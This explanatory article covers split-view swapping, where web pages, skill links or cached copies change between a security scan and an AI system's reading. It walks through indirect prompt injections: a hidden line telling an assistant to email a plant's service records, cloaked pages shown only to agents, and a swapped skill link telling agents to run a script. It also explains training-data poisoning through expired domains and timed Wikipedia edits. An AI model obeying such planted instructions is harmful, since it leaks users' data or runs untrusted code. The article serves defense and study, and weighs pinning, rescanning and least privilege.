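# Split-view content swapping: web pages that change after they are scanned and before an AI system reads them

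## What is split-view content swapping?

A split-view content swap is a change to a web page after a security scan and before an AI system reads it, so that the system reads different content from what was scanned. It can affect any system that checks a page and requests it again later, while answering a question or carrying out a task.

Suppose a manufacturer runs an AI assistant for its maintenance staff. On Monday the assistant's software adds a supplier's documentation page to its index, and an automated scan marks the page safe. On Thursday the page changes. It now contains the steps for updating a controller and a line, invisible in a browser, that instructs any AI system to email the plant's service records to an outside address. On Friday an engineer asks how to update the controller. The assistant finds the page in its index, still marked safe, requests it from the supplier's server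 and passes the new text to its language model. Monday's verdict was correct for the text that was scanned, but the server no longer returns that text.

### Pages, indexes and scans

A URL, or web address, specifies where to send a request but does not restrict what the server returns. Indexing means recording a URL, often with the page's text or a numerical representation of it, so that software can find the page later. A scan is an automated check of content for malware, hidden instructions or other harmful material, and a verdict is the scan's result.

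Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model retrieved text along with the user's question, so that the model can draw on material outside its training. Production systems select the best-matching documents from a large outside collection for each question, according to *TopoGuard* (2026), a paper on attacks against RAG. Some systems pass on text that they stored when they indexed the page. Others keep the URL and make a live fetch, which is a new request to the server. The engineer's assistant makes a live fetch, so Thursday's edit reaches the engineer. If the assistant had used the text stored on Monday, it would have given Monday's instructions. A web-browsing agent is a language model with tools for opening pages, following links and filling in forms, so it can also reach pages that nobody indexed.

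In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes attackers leaving such instructions in web documents for agents to find. The attack is possible because the user's request and the fetched page both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence from the page as a command. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, lists leaks of private data and unauthorized actions among the results. A swapped page can also do harm without containing any instructions. *Attacks by Content* takes its title from attacks that use only false information. For example, a wrong voltage on the supplier's page could lead to damaged equipment even if the assistant works as its designers intended.

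### A formal definition

What a server returns depends on more than the address. The content can be written as

x = f(u, t, v)

where u is the URL, t is the time of the request and v is the visitor, meaning whatever the server can learn about who is asking, such as the network address, the type of browser and any login cookies. The scanner receives

x_s = f(u, t_s, v_s)

and the model reads

x_u = f(u, t_u, v_u).

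The system records a verdict on x_s, files it under u, and later applies it to x_u. The last step is flawed whenever x_s and x_u differ. The way people approve agent skills has a similar flaw. These skills are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a fixed version of its content, so the skill keeps its approval even if its author changes it after installation.

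Most differences between x_s and x_u are harmless, such as a new date, price or advertisement. A difference is dangerous when a perfect scanner would pass x_s and block x_u. A better scanner, run at the same time on the same page, would not have helped the engineer, because Monday's text was safe.

Thursday's edit changes the page over time, so f(u, Monday, v) and f(u, Friday, v) differ even though the visitor is the same. A server can also return different content to different visitors at the same moment, so f(u, t, v_s) and f(u, t, v_u) can differ without an edit. Doing this deliberately is called cloaking. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* describes a site that would look benign to a person or a standard security crawler but would give an AI agent hidden instructions. Content can also differ between visitors for innocent reasons. *When 200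 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) compared what two kinds of client obtained from the same URLs, one of which rendered pages as a browser does. Its reviewing rules included a separate label for "shells", pages whose text amounts to a title, some navigation or a script loader.

Rescanning a page is more useful against swapping than against cloaking. If the company's scanner returned to the supplier's page on Friday morning, it would receive Thursday's edit. If the page were cloaked, the scanner might never receive the version shown to AI agents, because the server could recognize the scanner on every visit. An attacker can also combine the two methods by publishing a harmless page and later adding instructions that only AI agents receive.

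If a page was already harmful on Monday and the scanner passed it, that is a separate failure. In that case, x_u may equal x_s exactly, and the verdict was wrong from the start. Figures on scanner performance can include both this failure and mismatches between the object scanned and the object used. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on servers that supply tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks that took effect. Some of the attacks it missed used rewordings that its text patterns did not match, which is a detection failure. Others changed how the server behaved without altering the manifest, the description that the scanner inspects, so better pattern matching would not catch them.

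Sometimes no x_s exists, because the scan never covered the page. In about half of the 4,047 agent sessions in the same study, attacks arrived through material that a scan before deployment could not inspect, including web responses, files and users' own prompts. The Hacker News (2026) reported an experiment that has this gap and closely resembles the supplier example. AIR, a security firm, published a skill that directed agents to setup documentation at a link AIR controlled. The link led at first to the genuine documentation for a Google design tool. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script, which in this demonstration only collected the user's email address. The scanners had read the skill's own files but not the page behind the link, yet the system applied their verdict to that page too. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026)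 audited a copy of the skill in April, rated it "SAFE" and described AIR's domain as the vendor's.

Such pointers are common. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. The figure calls for some caution because AIR conducted the survey and was launching a managed marketplace for skills. It also counts all links that someone could swap, and far fewer have actually been swapped.

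Two related attacks fall outside the definition. In index poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a collection so that the system will retrieve them, and the planted text may never change. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) distinguishes index poisoning from the attack it studies, in which something such as a compromised cache rewrites passages after retrieval and before they enter the prompt. A person carrying out a split-view swap only needs to control the page and does not need access to the company's index or cache.

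### Checking a path and opening a file

This kind of flaw is known in computer security as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. It occurs when a program checks a condition, assumes that it still holds and acts after it has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) take that definition from a 1996 article on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger and apply it to AI agents that make several tool calls in a row.

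*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, which comes from Unix-style file systems. A program with administrator rights receives a file path from an ordinary user. It calls one system function to check that the user may access the file, then another to open it. Between the two calls, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects one path to another, and points it at a protected file such as the list of passwords. The program then opens the protected file and operates on it with rights the user lacks. The program wrongly assumed that the path would still lead to the file it had checked. The system looks up the path again at each call, so anyone who can modify the directory can change which file the program opens.

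A URL corresponds to the path, the page's content to the file, Monday's scan to the permission check, and Friday's live fetch to the opening of the file. The web version gives the attacker more time. Someone attacking a file must make the change in the short gap between two calls, whereas whoever controls the supplier's page can edit it at any time between Monday and Friday and leave the edit in place. The gap is also harder to close on the web. An operating system can combine the check and the opening into one operation because it carries out both, but the supplier's server belongs to someone else. Even if that server reports that the page is unchanged, the report offers little assurance if the server's operator or an intruder made the change.

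Jiang and colleagues study a similar problem over a shorter time, in which a page changes in the seconds between when an agent observes it and when it clicks. They exclude prompt injection, but their formal condition has the same two parts as the one above. The state of the page must change between check and use, and the agent's action must land on a different target as a result. An advertisement that loads at the bottom of the page meets only the first part.

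### The term's origin in training data

The phrase "split view" comes from research on training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "split-view poisoning" to an attack on image datasets that their maintainers publish as lists of URLs with captions or labels. A researcher who later downloads the images to train a model may receive different ones from those the maintainer collected, because the images can change while the list of URLs stays the same. A footnote in the paper compares this to the difference in the programming language C between a pointer to constant data and a constant pointer to data that may change. People who use such datasets tend to assume that they have the first, when they actually have the second.

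Applying the term to inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions or carries out tasks, extends its original meaning. The timing is the same, with the maintainer's collection corresponding to t_s and the later download to t_u, but the effects differ. Altered training data affects the model trained on it and can influence every later user of that model. A page swapped before a live fetch affects the particular answer or task for which the system fetched it, and a single page may be enough. The dataset study is good evidence that someone new can gain control of the content behind an old list of URLs, but it did not measure how often an assistant reads a page that has changed since its scan.

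### Three kinds of response

A swap can cause harm only if the content has changed since the scan, the system relies on the earlier scan's verdict, and the new content is capable of causing harm. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the harm, so each gives a different kind of defense.

A system can make x_u equal x_s by using only the content it scanned. It can answer from a snapshot, a stored copy of the page as it stood on Monday. It can also fetch the page again and accept it only if it matches the version recorded earlier, which is called pinning. Pinning usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the content that in practice changes whenever the content does. File-system programmers follow the same principle when a program opens a file early and then uses the open file instead of its path. For agent skills, *Context Matters* (2026) recommends immutable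 snapshots. With this defense, the assistant would give Monday's instructions on Friday or reject the page, even if Thursday's edit had been the supplier's correction of a dangerous error. If the scanner had wrongly passed a harmful page, a snapshot of it would be just as harmful.

Alternatively, the system can scan x_u itself, the text fetched on Friday. This is like merging the check and the use of a file into one operation, and it works only if the scanner reads the same copy that goes to the model. If the scanner and the assistant make separate requests, the gap shrinks from days to seconds, but the page can still change in between, and a cloaking server could answer the two requests differently. Every fetch also has to wait for a scan, and the scanner can still fail to detect an attack.

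The remaining option is to limit what x_u can cause. Lilienthal and Hong list least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights its task requires, among the classic defenses against TOCTOU errors. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an injection that succeeds against an agent but deletes nothing, because the agent has no permission to delete files through the command line. Other designs keep the page's text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* reports a proposal to split an agent into a planner that never handles web content directly and an isolated component that browses and cleans what it finds. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the main agent receives placeholders instead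 of reviews and other third-party text, and a quarantined second model analyzes the hidden text. That scheme depends on the website's owner to mark the untrusted parts of the page, so it offers little protection when the owner, or someone who has taken over the site, swaps the page.

In the supplier example, an assistant that could not send email could not have sent out the service records, but it could still have repeated a wrong voltage to the engineer. Restricting an assistant's actions does not keep false content out of its answers. To address that problem, *Attacks by Content* proposes that agents look for further evidence and weigh a page's claims against it.

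## What did the original attack on training datasets show?

Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could get altered examples into a training dataset with hundreds of millions of entries. They described one attack on datasets that maintainers publish as lists of web addresses, and another on datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Most earlier research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, had assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and had studied the damage.

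### Datasets published as lists

Maintainers leave the images out of these lists because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion images, which take up several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train a model on the images has to use a program to download them.

Some maintainers scan the images before they release the list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its curators downloaded the images, discarded those that automated filters flagged as unsafe, and released a table of web addresses, captions and other metadata. Every user then has to download the images again, so users receive copies that the filters never checked.

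Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money, modest skills and no inside knowledge. The attacker can read the public list and change what a few of its addresses return, but cannot edit the captions or add addresses. They also assume that the list's maintainer and the makers of the downloading program are honest. The attack depends on people not comparing the images they download with the originals, but the attacker does not need to know when a download will happen.

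### Buying expired domains

The owner of a domain name usually has to renew it every year. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and answer requests for all the old addresses on it. An attacker could also break into a website or intercept its traffic, but Carlini and colleagues considered only expired domains.

In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets from two data centers. They counted a name as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, was also selling it that August. They left out names that speculators were reselling, which tend to be expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of images each hosted per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. Later they added three datasets released in 2023. The table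 gives their results for eight of the thirteen datasets, with the number of downloads they detected each month.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
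| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | not measured |

Across all thirteen datasets, the share that $1,000 would buy ranged from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, which does not match its table. Older datasets generally had a larger share of images on expired domains, though COYO-700M had a larger share than CC-3M, which is four years older.

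The study's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second. The price is for one year at Google Domains' July 2023 rates. Carlini and colleagues used 0.01% because earlier poisoning experiments had often succeeded with about that share of the data.

A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during the study, and Carlini and colleagues checked it the same day. Domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some of the earliest domains had expired in the meantime.

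### Who was still downloading the images?

Controlling an old address helps an attacker only if people still request it. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets and logged every request from August 2022 onward. For each dataset, they chose the three expired domains that had hosted the most images and three more at random.

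About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To identify dataset downloads, the researchers counted a network address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images that they controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for images on the dataset's list. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 addresses to 64. Many visitors requested one dataset's images in exactly the order of its published list. That order is random, so these visitors were very likely downloading the dataset, which supports the method.

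Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because their counting rule missed anyone who spread a download over several network addresses or fetched only part of a list. They could not tell from the logs how many of these downloads were used to train a model.

The researchers did not poison any datasets. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which makes standard downloading programs skip the image. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

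Judging by the logs, an attacker could also combine this method with cloaking. About 77% of the traffic carried the same browser label, for an outdated version of Firefox. That label is written into the code of img2dataset, the most popular downloading program. A server could use that label to send altered images to people building datasets and harmless ones to most other visitors.

### The search for real attacks

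Since this weakness had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. They had the original files for CC-3M, so they compared how the images looked and found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and which returned an advertisement for every image. They found two more domains with a stricter comparison of the files themselves, but the owners of those two had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

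The researchers found no malicious domain in LAION-400M either, though this search was weaker. They had only numerical summaries of the original images, not the files. Because 183 million images had changed by August 2022, they could inspect only a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. A careful attacker who altered a thousand images on a few small domains could easily have escaped that search. The result is good evidence against large, careless attacks up to 2022, but weaker evidence against small ones.

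### What a thousand images did to a model

Earlier experiments had poisoned models trained on about three million images, but the attacker could write the captions as well as change the images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack would work on a dataset more than 100 times larger when the attacker could change only the images. They altered their own copy of LAION-400M, so none of the altered images reached the web.

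They used the copy to train an OpenCLIP model, which represents images and text as lists of numbers and learns to place each image close to its caption. It classifies a picture by finding the closest label. For a label such as "apple", the researchers chose 1,000 entries whose captions contained the word and whose images were on domains for sale. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, so that training would move that picture toward "apple". They repeated this for ten labels, using domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. The trained model gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases.

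A second test targeted the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter blocks pictures that too closely match any of a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images whose captions the dataset had labeled unsafe. The filter then blocked about 90% of the harmless pictures (above 90% in the paper's main text, 90% in its appendix).

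The 1,000 images altered for each target make up only 0.00025% of LAION-400M, a fortieth of the share that $60 would buy. But there were only ten targets for each goal, so one more success or failure would move either rate by ten percentage points. To save computation, the researchers also trained a single model on all twenty targets. That model saw up to 20,000 altered images, so the experiment does not show whether 1,000 alone would have worked equally well.

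### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Carlini and colleagues described an attack on Wikipedia that they called frontrunning. The attacker may not need lasting control of a page, which a domain owner has. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site and publishes snapshots instead, which the makers of training datasets use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot process reaches it, the edit stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page. The stored copy is then harmful while the live page is clean, the reverse of the supplier example.

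The attack requires a good prediction of when the process will reach a given article. At the time of the study, the process for English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace. The time for article i is therefore roughly

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

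where t_0 is the start of the current snapshot, t_0,prev is the start of the previous one, and t_i,prev is when the previous process reached the article. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting times. It does not publish t_i,prev, but anyone can estimate it by checking which edits made it into the previous snapshot. Because the programs work in order, edits to neighboring articles narrow the estimate further. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the snapshot, on average.

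They then needed to know how long a malicious edit would survive. They considered it unethical to vandalize Wikipedia themselves, so they examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the words editors use in their comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

An attempt fails if the edit comes after the snapshot or if someone reverts it before then. Editing earlier reduces the first risk and increases the second. Carlini and colleagues calculated the chance of success for every article and found that the best timing gave an average of 6.5%, which they described as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison.

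This is an estimate from past records, and several of its assumptions favor the attacker. It assumes that someone could edit every article at the right moment without being rate-limited or banned, although Carlini and colleagues accept that these restrictions would probably lower the share in practice. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. Other assumptions work against the attacker, who gets only one attempt per article, and uncertain intervals are set at the end less favorable to the attack. The figure is therefore more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit will reach the snapshot than as a forecast for the whole encyclopedia. When Carlini and colleagues applied the same analysis to 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions have shorter and more predictable snapshots.

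### Are these datasets still exposed?

The measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and no later study appears to have repeated the domain count. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes of their images. According to *DataComp* (2023), the metadata for CommonPool also include a hash for each image to guard against poisoning. These hashes protect only people whose download software checks them. The three datasets from 2023 that Carlini and colleagues added to their study had no hashes.

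Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the study, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked these checks. They compared the attack to SQL injection, an old method of breaking into databases that still works because many programmers leave out a known defense. The reviewers were right that the attack breaks no existing defense, but the reply matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust a dataset.

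People also still download images from published lists. Hong and colleagues found that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024, although these figures count copies of the lists, not complete downloads of the images. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that about 1.12 billion of the 1.39 billion addresses in DataComp-1B, a subset of CommonPool, were still valid. In a newer DataComp download, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) obtained 76.1% of the images it had tried by April 2026. Neither figure measures exposure to the attack, because an address can fail when someone deletes the image or blocks the downloader, and a domain that an attacker has bought would count as working.

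The checks that researchers describe are mostly for missing or damaged files. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked whether each image in a sample from LAION-5B was available from its server. *Theia* (2026), which collects photographs of disasters and accidents from a published list, uses a downloading program that confirms each file has arrived complete. A swapped image would pass both checks. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoided the problem by storing its own copies of the images, which was possible because they are in the public domain.

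*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls both attacks "viable threats". It repeats the original $60 and 6.5% figures without new measurements and leaves out the warning that edit limits and bans would probably keep the Wikipedia figure lower.

### How training differs from inference

Altered training data affects a model only by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This usually takes many examples, though perhaps fewer than percentages suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.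 If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset, a larger dataset offers less protection than the 0.01% figure implies.

Poisoned documents can also be removed while the dataset is being prepared. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often an attacker could get text into the final dataset by posting comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the web pages sampled. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Further training can then weaken the effect. In the same study, a 709-million-parameter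 model kept less than 15% of the planted bias after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

A page retrieved at inference skips all of these steps, so a single page can change an answer immediately. The harm reaches only people whose questions lead to that page while the change is in place, and if the assistant fetches pages live, correcting the page protects the next person who asks. A poisoned model stays faulty after the original page is gone, and its developers may have to retrain it to fix it.

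The attacker's main difficulty at inference is getting the system to retrieve the page. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) found that poisoned documents in a retrieval system were more successful with questions about sports, entertainment and gaming than with questions about science, economics or literature. One likely reason is that the poisoned text shared more words with the first group of questions. A split-view swap can avoid this difficulty. If a system searches an index made from the page's earlier text and then fetches the live page, the harmless text matches the question, so the replacement does not have to resemble it.

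Someone poisoning a training set can buy whichever expired domains host the most images per dollar, or the cheapest ones with suitable captions, but someone targeting an assistant needs a page that it will retrieve for a particular question. Controlling a random 0.01% of the assistant's index would rarely provide such a page.

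## When does an AI system fetch a page again after it was scanned?

Changing a page affects an assistant's answers only if the new text reaches the model. That depends on where the system gets the text when it needs the page.

The table lists five designs. Its examples include two tools for developers, described in Google Cloud's *URL context* and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. Anthropic's tool appears twice because it combines two of the designs.

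| Design | What the scanner read | What the model reads | Who holds that text | How long the gap can last | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | The text copied at indexing | The same copy | The system's operator | No gap until the next re-index | Google's tool, for pages in Google's index |
| Stored summary | The page as it was at indexing | A new copy from the website | The page's owner | From indexing until the question, possibly months | The supplier's page in the maintenance example |
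| Search result | The page at the search engine's last visit, if the engine scanned it at all | A new copy from the website | The page's owner | From the search engine's last visit until the agent opens the page | Anthropic's tool combined with web search |
| Link in approved material | The document, tool description or skill, often without the linked page | The linked page as it is when the agent follows the link | Whoever controls the linked address | As long as the approval stands | AIR's skill |
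| Cache | The page at scan time, which may be before or after the cache copied it | The cached copy until it expires, then a new one | The cache's operator, then the page's owner | Until the copy expires, and again after each refresh | Anthropic's tool in its default setting |

### Text stored at indexing

An assistant that answers from stored text makes no request to the website when a user asks a question, so nobody can swap the page at that moment. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a typical RAG system, unlike live web search, draws on a fixed collection whose sources are known in advance and which few people can alter.

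The operator still has to update the collection, and every re-index fetches pages again. If the maintenance assistant had stored Monday's text and re-indexed its pages every Sunday, it would copy Thursday's edit that Sunday. The scanner might catch the hidden line if the software scans every page whose text has changed. But if the software scans only addresses that are new to the index, it would skip the supplier's page and rely on Monday's result. The altered text would then reach every engineer who asks about the controller that week, even if the supplier repairs the page the next morning.

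Google's URL context tool, which lets Gemini models read particular web pages, first looks for a page in Google's web index, according to Google Cloud. It fetches the live page only if the index doesn't have it, for example because the page is very new. Google Cloud nevertheless introduces the tool as fetching live versions of pages. It warns that the index may be out of date but gives no maximum age.

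The tool performs "a content moderation check on the URL" and rejects addresses that fail. That could mean it checks the page's text or only the address. Google Cloud does not explain when the check happens or whether it covers the copy that Gemini reads. The example response lists each address and whether retrieval succeeded, but not when the page was retrieved or whether the text came from the index.

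*Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, a report on an outside test, tried to infer from the amount of text returned whether the tool had read a cached or a live copy. Three requests for the same YouTube video produced 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens, the units in which models process text, and the report suggests that a mix of cached and live copies caused the difference. This is weak evidence, because the tool may not process a video the same way every time, and Google Cloud lists YouTube videos as unsupported.

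### Pages fetched after the system selects them

Some indexes hold too little text to answer from, perhaps only a short summary of each page or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that roughly represents a text's meaning. The software compares the question with these entries, selects the closest page and requests it from the website. If the maintenance assistant works this way, it uses Monday's text to decide whether to choose the supplier's page, but answers from Friday's text. The index would also be of little use for detecting the change, because an embedding does not preserve exact wording and may barely change when one line is added to a long manual.

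With web search, a separate company usually runs the index. The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets, and the agent opens the links it selects. The agent's operator may have no verdict on these pages and may only assume that the search engine leaves out dangerous ones. An edit to a page appears in the snippets only after the search engine visits the page again, but an agent that opens the page gets the edited version immediately.

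Zhang and colleagues tested both snippets and full pages on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They used software to alter what the agents received, without changing the real web. When the agents saw only snippets, adding as few as 13 words to one result put the name the researchers were promoting into 38–51% of reports. When the agents saw complete Reddit threads, with the added text making up at most 4% of each, the name appeared in 30–53% of reports. Both ranges count only runs in which the altered text reached the agent, so they measure the effect of a changed page, not how often pages change after a scan.

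The same study suggests that an attacker can often predict which pages an agent will open. One open research agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. To influence those answers, an attacker could add text to a page that agents already use, on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, without having to own a website or get a search engine to list a new page.

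Anthropic's web fetch tool follows this design when a developer combines it with the company's search tool. Claude searches the web, then chooses which results to fetch. Anthropic limits the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those in search results and in pages fetched earlier. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick Claude into sending private data to an invented address. The limit does not stop a swap, because a swapped page keeps its address. A fetched page can also supply further addresses, so one page can lead Claude to others that nobody has scanned. Developers can restrict the tool to chosen domains, but the tool's documentation does not describe any scan of a page's text.

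### Links inside approved material

A company may review a document, a tool description or an agent skill once and then let its agents use it for months. If it contains a link, an agent may follow that link long after the review. In AIR's experiment, even a scanner that opened the link during the review would have found nothing wrong, because the link still led to Google's genuine documentation. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that Anthropic's documentation warns against skills that fetch outside addresses, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

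Li and colleagues describe cases of this problem in which the link leads to software. A skill may tell an agent to download a script from a web address and run it immediately. A script inside the skill may also require a package, a ready-made piece of code from a public registry, without specifying a version. The computer installs whichever version is current when the script runs. A review cannot find a malicious version that nobody has published yet. Skills written by language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names later, much like buying an expired domain.

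Refusing every skill with a link would be impractical. The security company PromptArmor's *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls* found web addresses in 522,456 of 1,046,413 skills, almost exactly half. AIR's survey gave a figure of one in eight because it counted only untrusted sources of instructions. PromptArmor's count includes addresses that skills send data to as well as those they take data from.

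Established companies publish such skills too. Mondoo, another security company, warns that a web-design skill from the web-hosting company Vercel fetches and follows remote instructions. Snyk (2026), which also audits skills, gave a medium risk rating to a skill that requires agents to read two pages of Anthropic's documentation whenever it runs. The warning is reasonable because those pages guide the agent and can change. But the scanner could only report the link, since it couldn't check what the pages would contain later. If a large share of skills carries similar warnings, many users will probably ignore them.

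The gap can last as long as the skill remains installed. Li and colleagues point out that removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies on users' computers. Even if a later scan correctly labels the skill malicious, agents may keep using it and following its links.

### Pages held in a cache

A cache keeps copies of recently fetched pages so that software does not have to request them again each time. Anthropic's web fetch tool uses one by default. Anthropic warns that the returned text may not be the latest version and that the cache's behavior may change, but does not state how long a copy lasts. A newer edition of the *web fetch tool* documentation describes a setting that forces a new fetch. Anthropic recommends it only when the user asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly, because bypassing the cache slows the response.

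If the cache copied the page at time t_c, the model reads

x_u = f(u, t_c, v_c)

where v_c is the program that filled the cache. The time of the question no longer matters as long as the copy has not expired. Suppose a cache keeps pages for a day. An attacker edits the supplier's page at noon on Thursday, the cache copies it five minutes later, and the attacker then restores the original. A scan of the live page on Friday morning finds nothing wrong, but an engineer who asks an hour later receives the harmful copy.

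A cache can also protect the engineer by holding a harmless copy while the live page is harmful. The protection ends when the copy expires and the next request fetches whatever the website returns. Unless the system scans the page at each refresh, it will apply the old scan result to the new text.

Anthropic's tool attaches a timestamp to each result. The documentation defines it as when "the content was retrieved", which could be when the cache copied the page or when the tool read the cache. In the second case, a developer cannot use the timestamp to work out how old the text is.

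Users may not notice an old copy either. In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a user reports that Claude insisted Slack's documentation set limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The limits on the live page were 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude had linked to the correct page, and it repeated the mistake when the user switched models. The user thought the cache was the most likely cause.

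### Why the earlier scan misses the change

A scanner checks the bytes it receives, but a system usually stores the verdict under the page's address. The system knows the address before it fetches anything, so it can refuse a page with a bad verdict without contacting the website. It can also reuse one scan for many questions.

Friday's lookup uses only the address, so it returns "safe" whether or not the page has changed. A verdict tied to the page's exact bytes would not apply to a changed page, but the system would need a new verdict whenever the page showed a different date or advertisement.

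Some checks apply to an entire domain. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an outside analysis of Anthropic's coding agent, found that the agent's fetching tool checked the site's domain name with an Anthropic server, which allowed or refused the fetch. The analysis could not determine the exact rules, and Anthropic may have changed the process since. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no internet access by default during its tasks, but developers can allow it to contact chosen domains. A ready-made list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes github.com and githubusercontent.com, which host files from many independent authors. Approving those domains also approves any pages added to them later. OpenAI warns that a GitHub issue could contain hidden instructions that make Codex leak information about a user's code.

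When approval of an agent skill is tied to its name, the approval can also cover access rights that a later version adds. *skills registry threat models* (2026) describes update programs that reinstall each skill without asking for permission again, even when the new version requires an additional password or key.

### Other ways the scanned text can differ

The scanner and the model can read different text even if the page never changes (x_s = x_u), because the scanner extracts text with one method, g_s, and the program that prepares text for the model uses another, g_u. The scanner's verdict applies to g_s(x_s), but the model reads g_u(x_u).

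Anthropic's tool, for example, does not run JavaScript, the code that many pages use to build or change their text. A scanner that runs it may see text that Claude does not, or miss text that the code removes. Developers can also have the tool cut long pages short, and newer versions let Claude write code that selects parts of a page before reading them. If a scanner reads only the beginning of a long document, Claude may select a passage that the scanner did not read.

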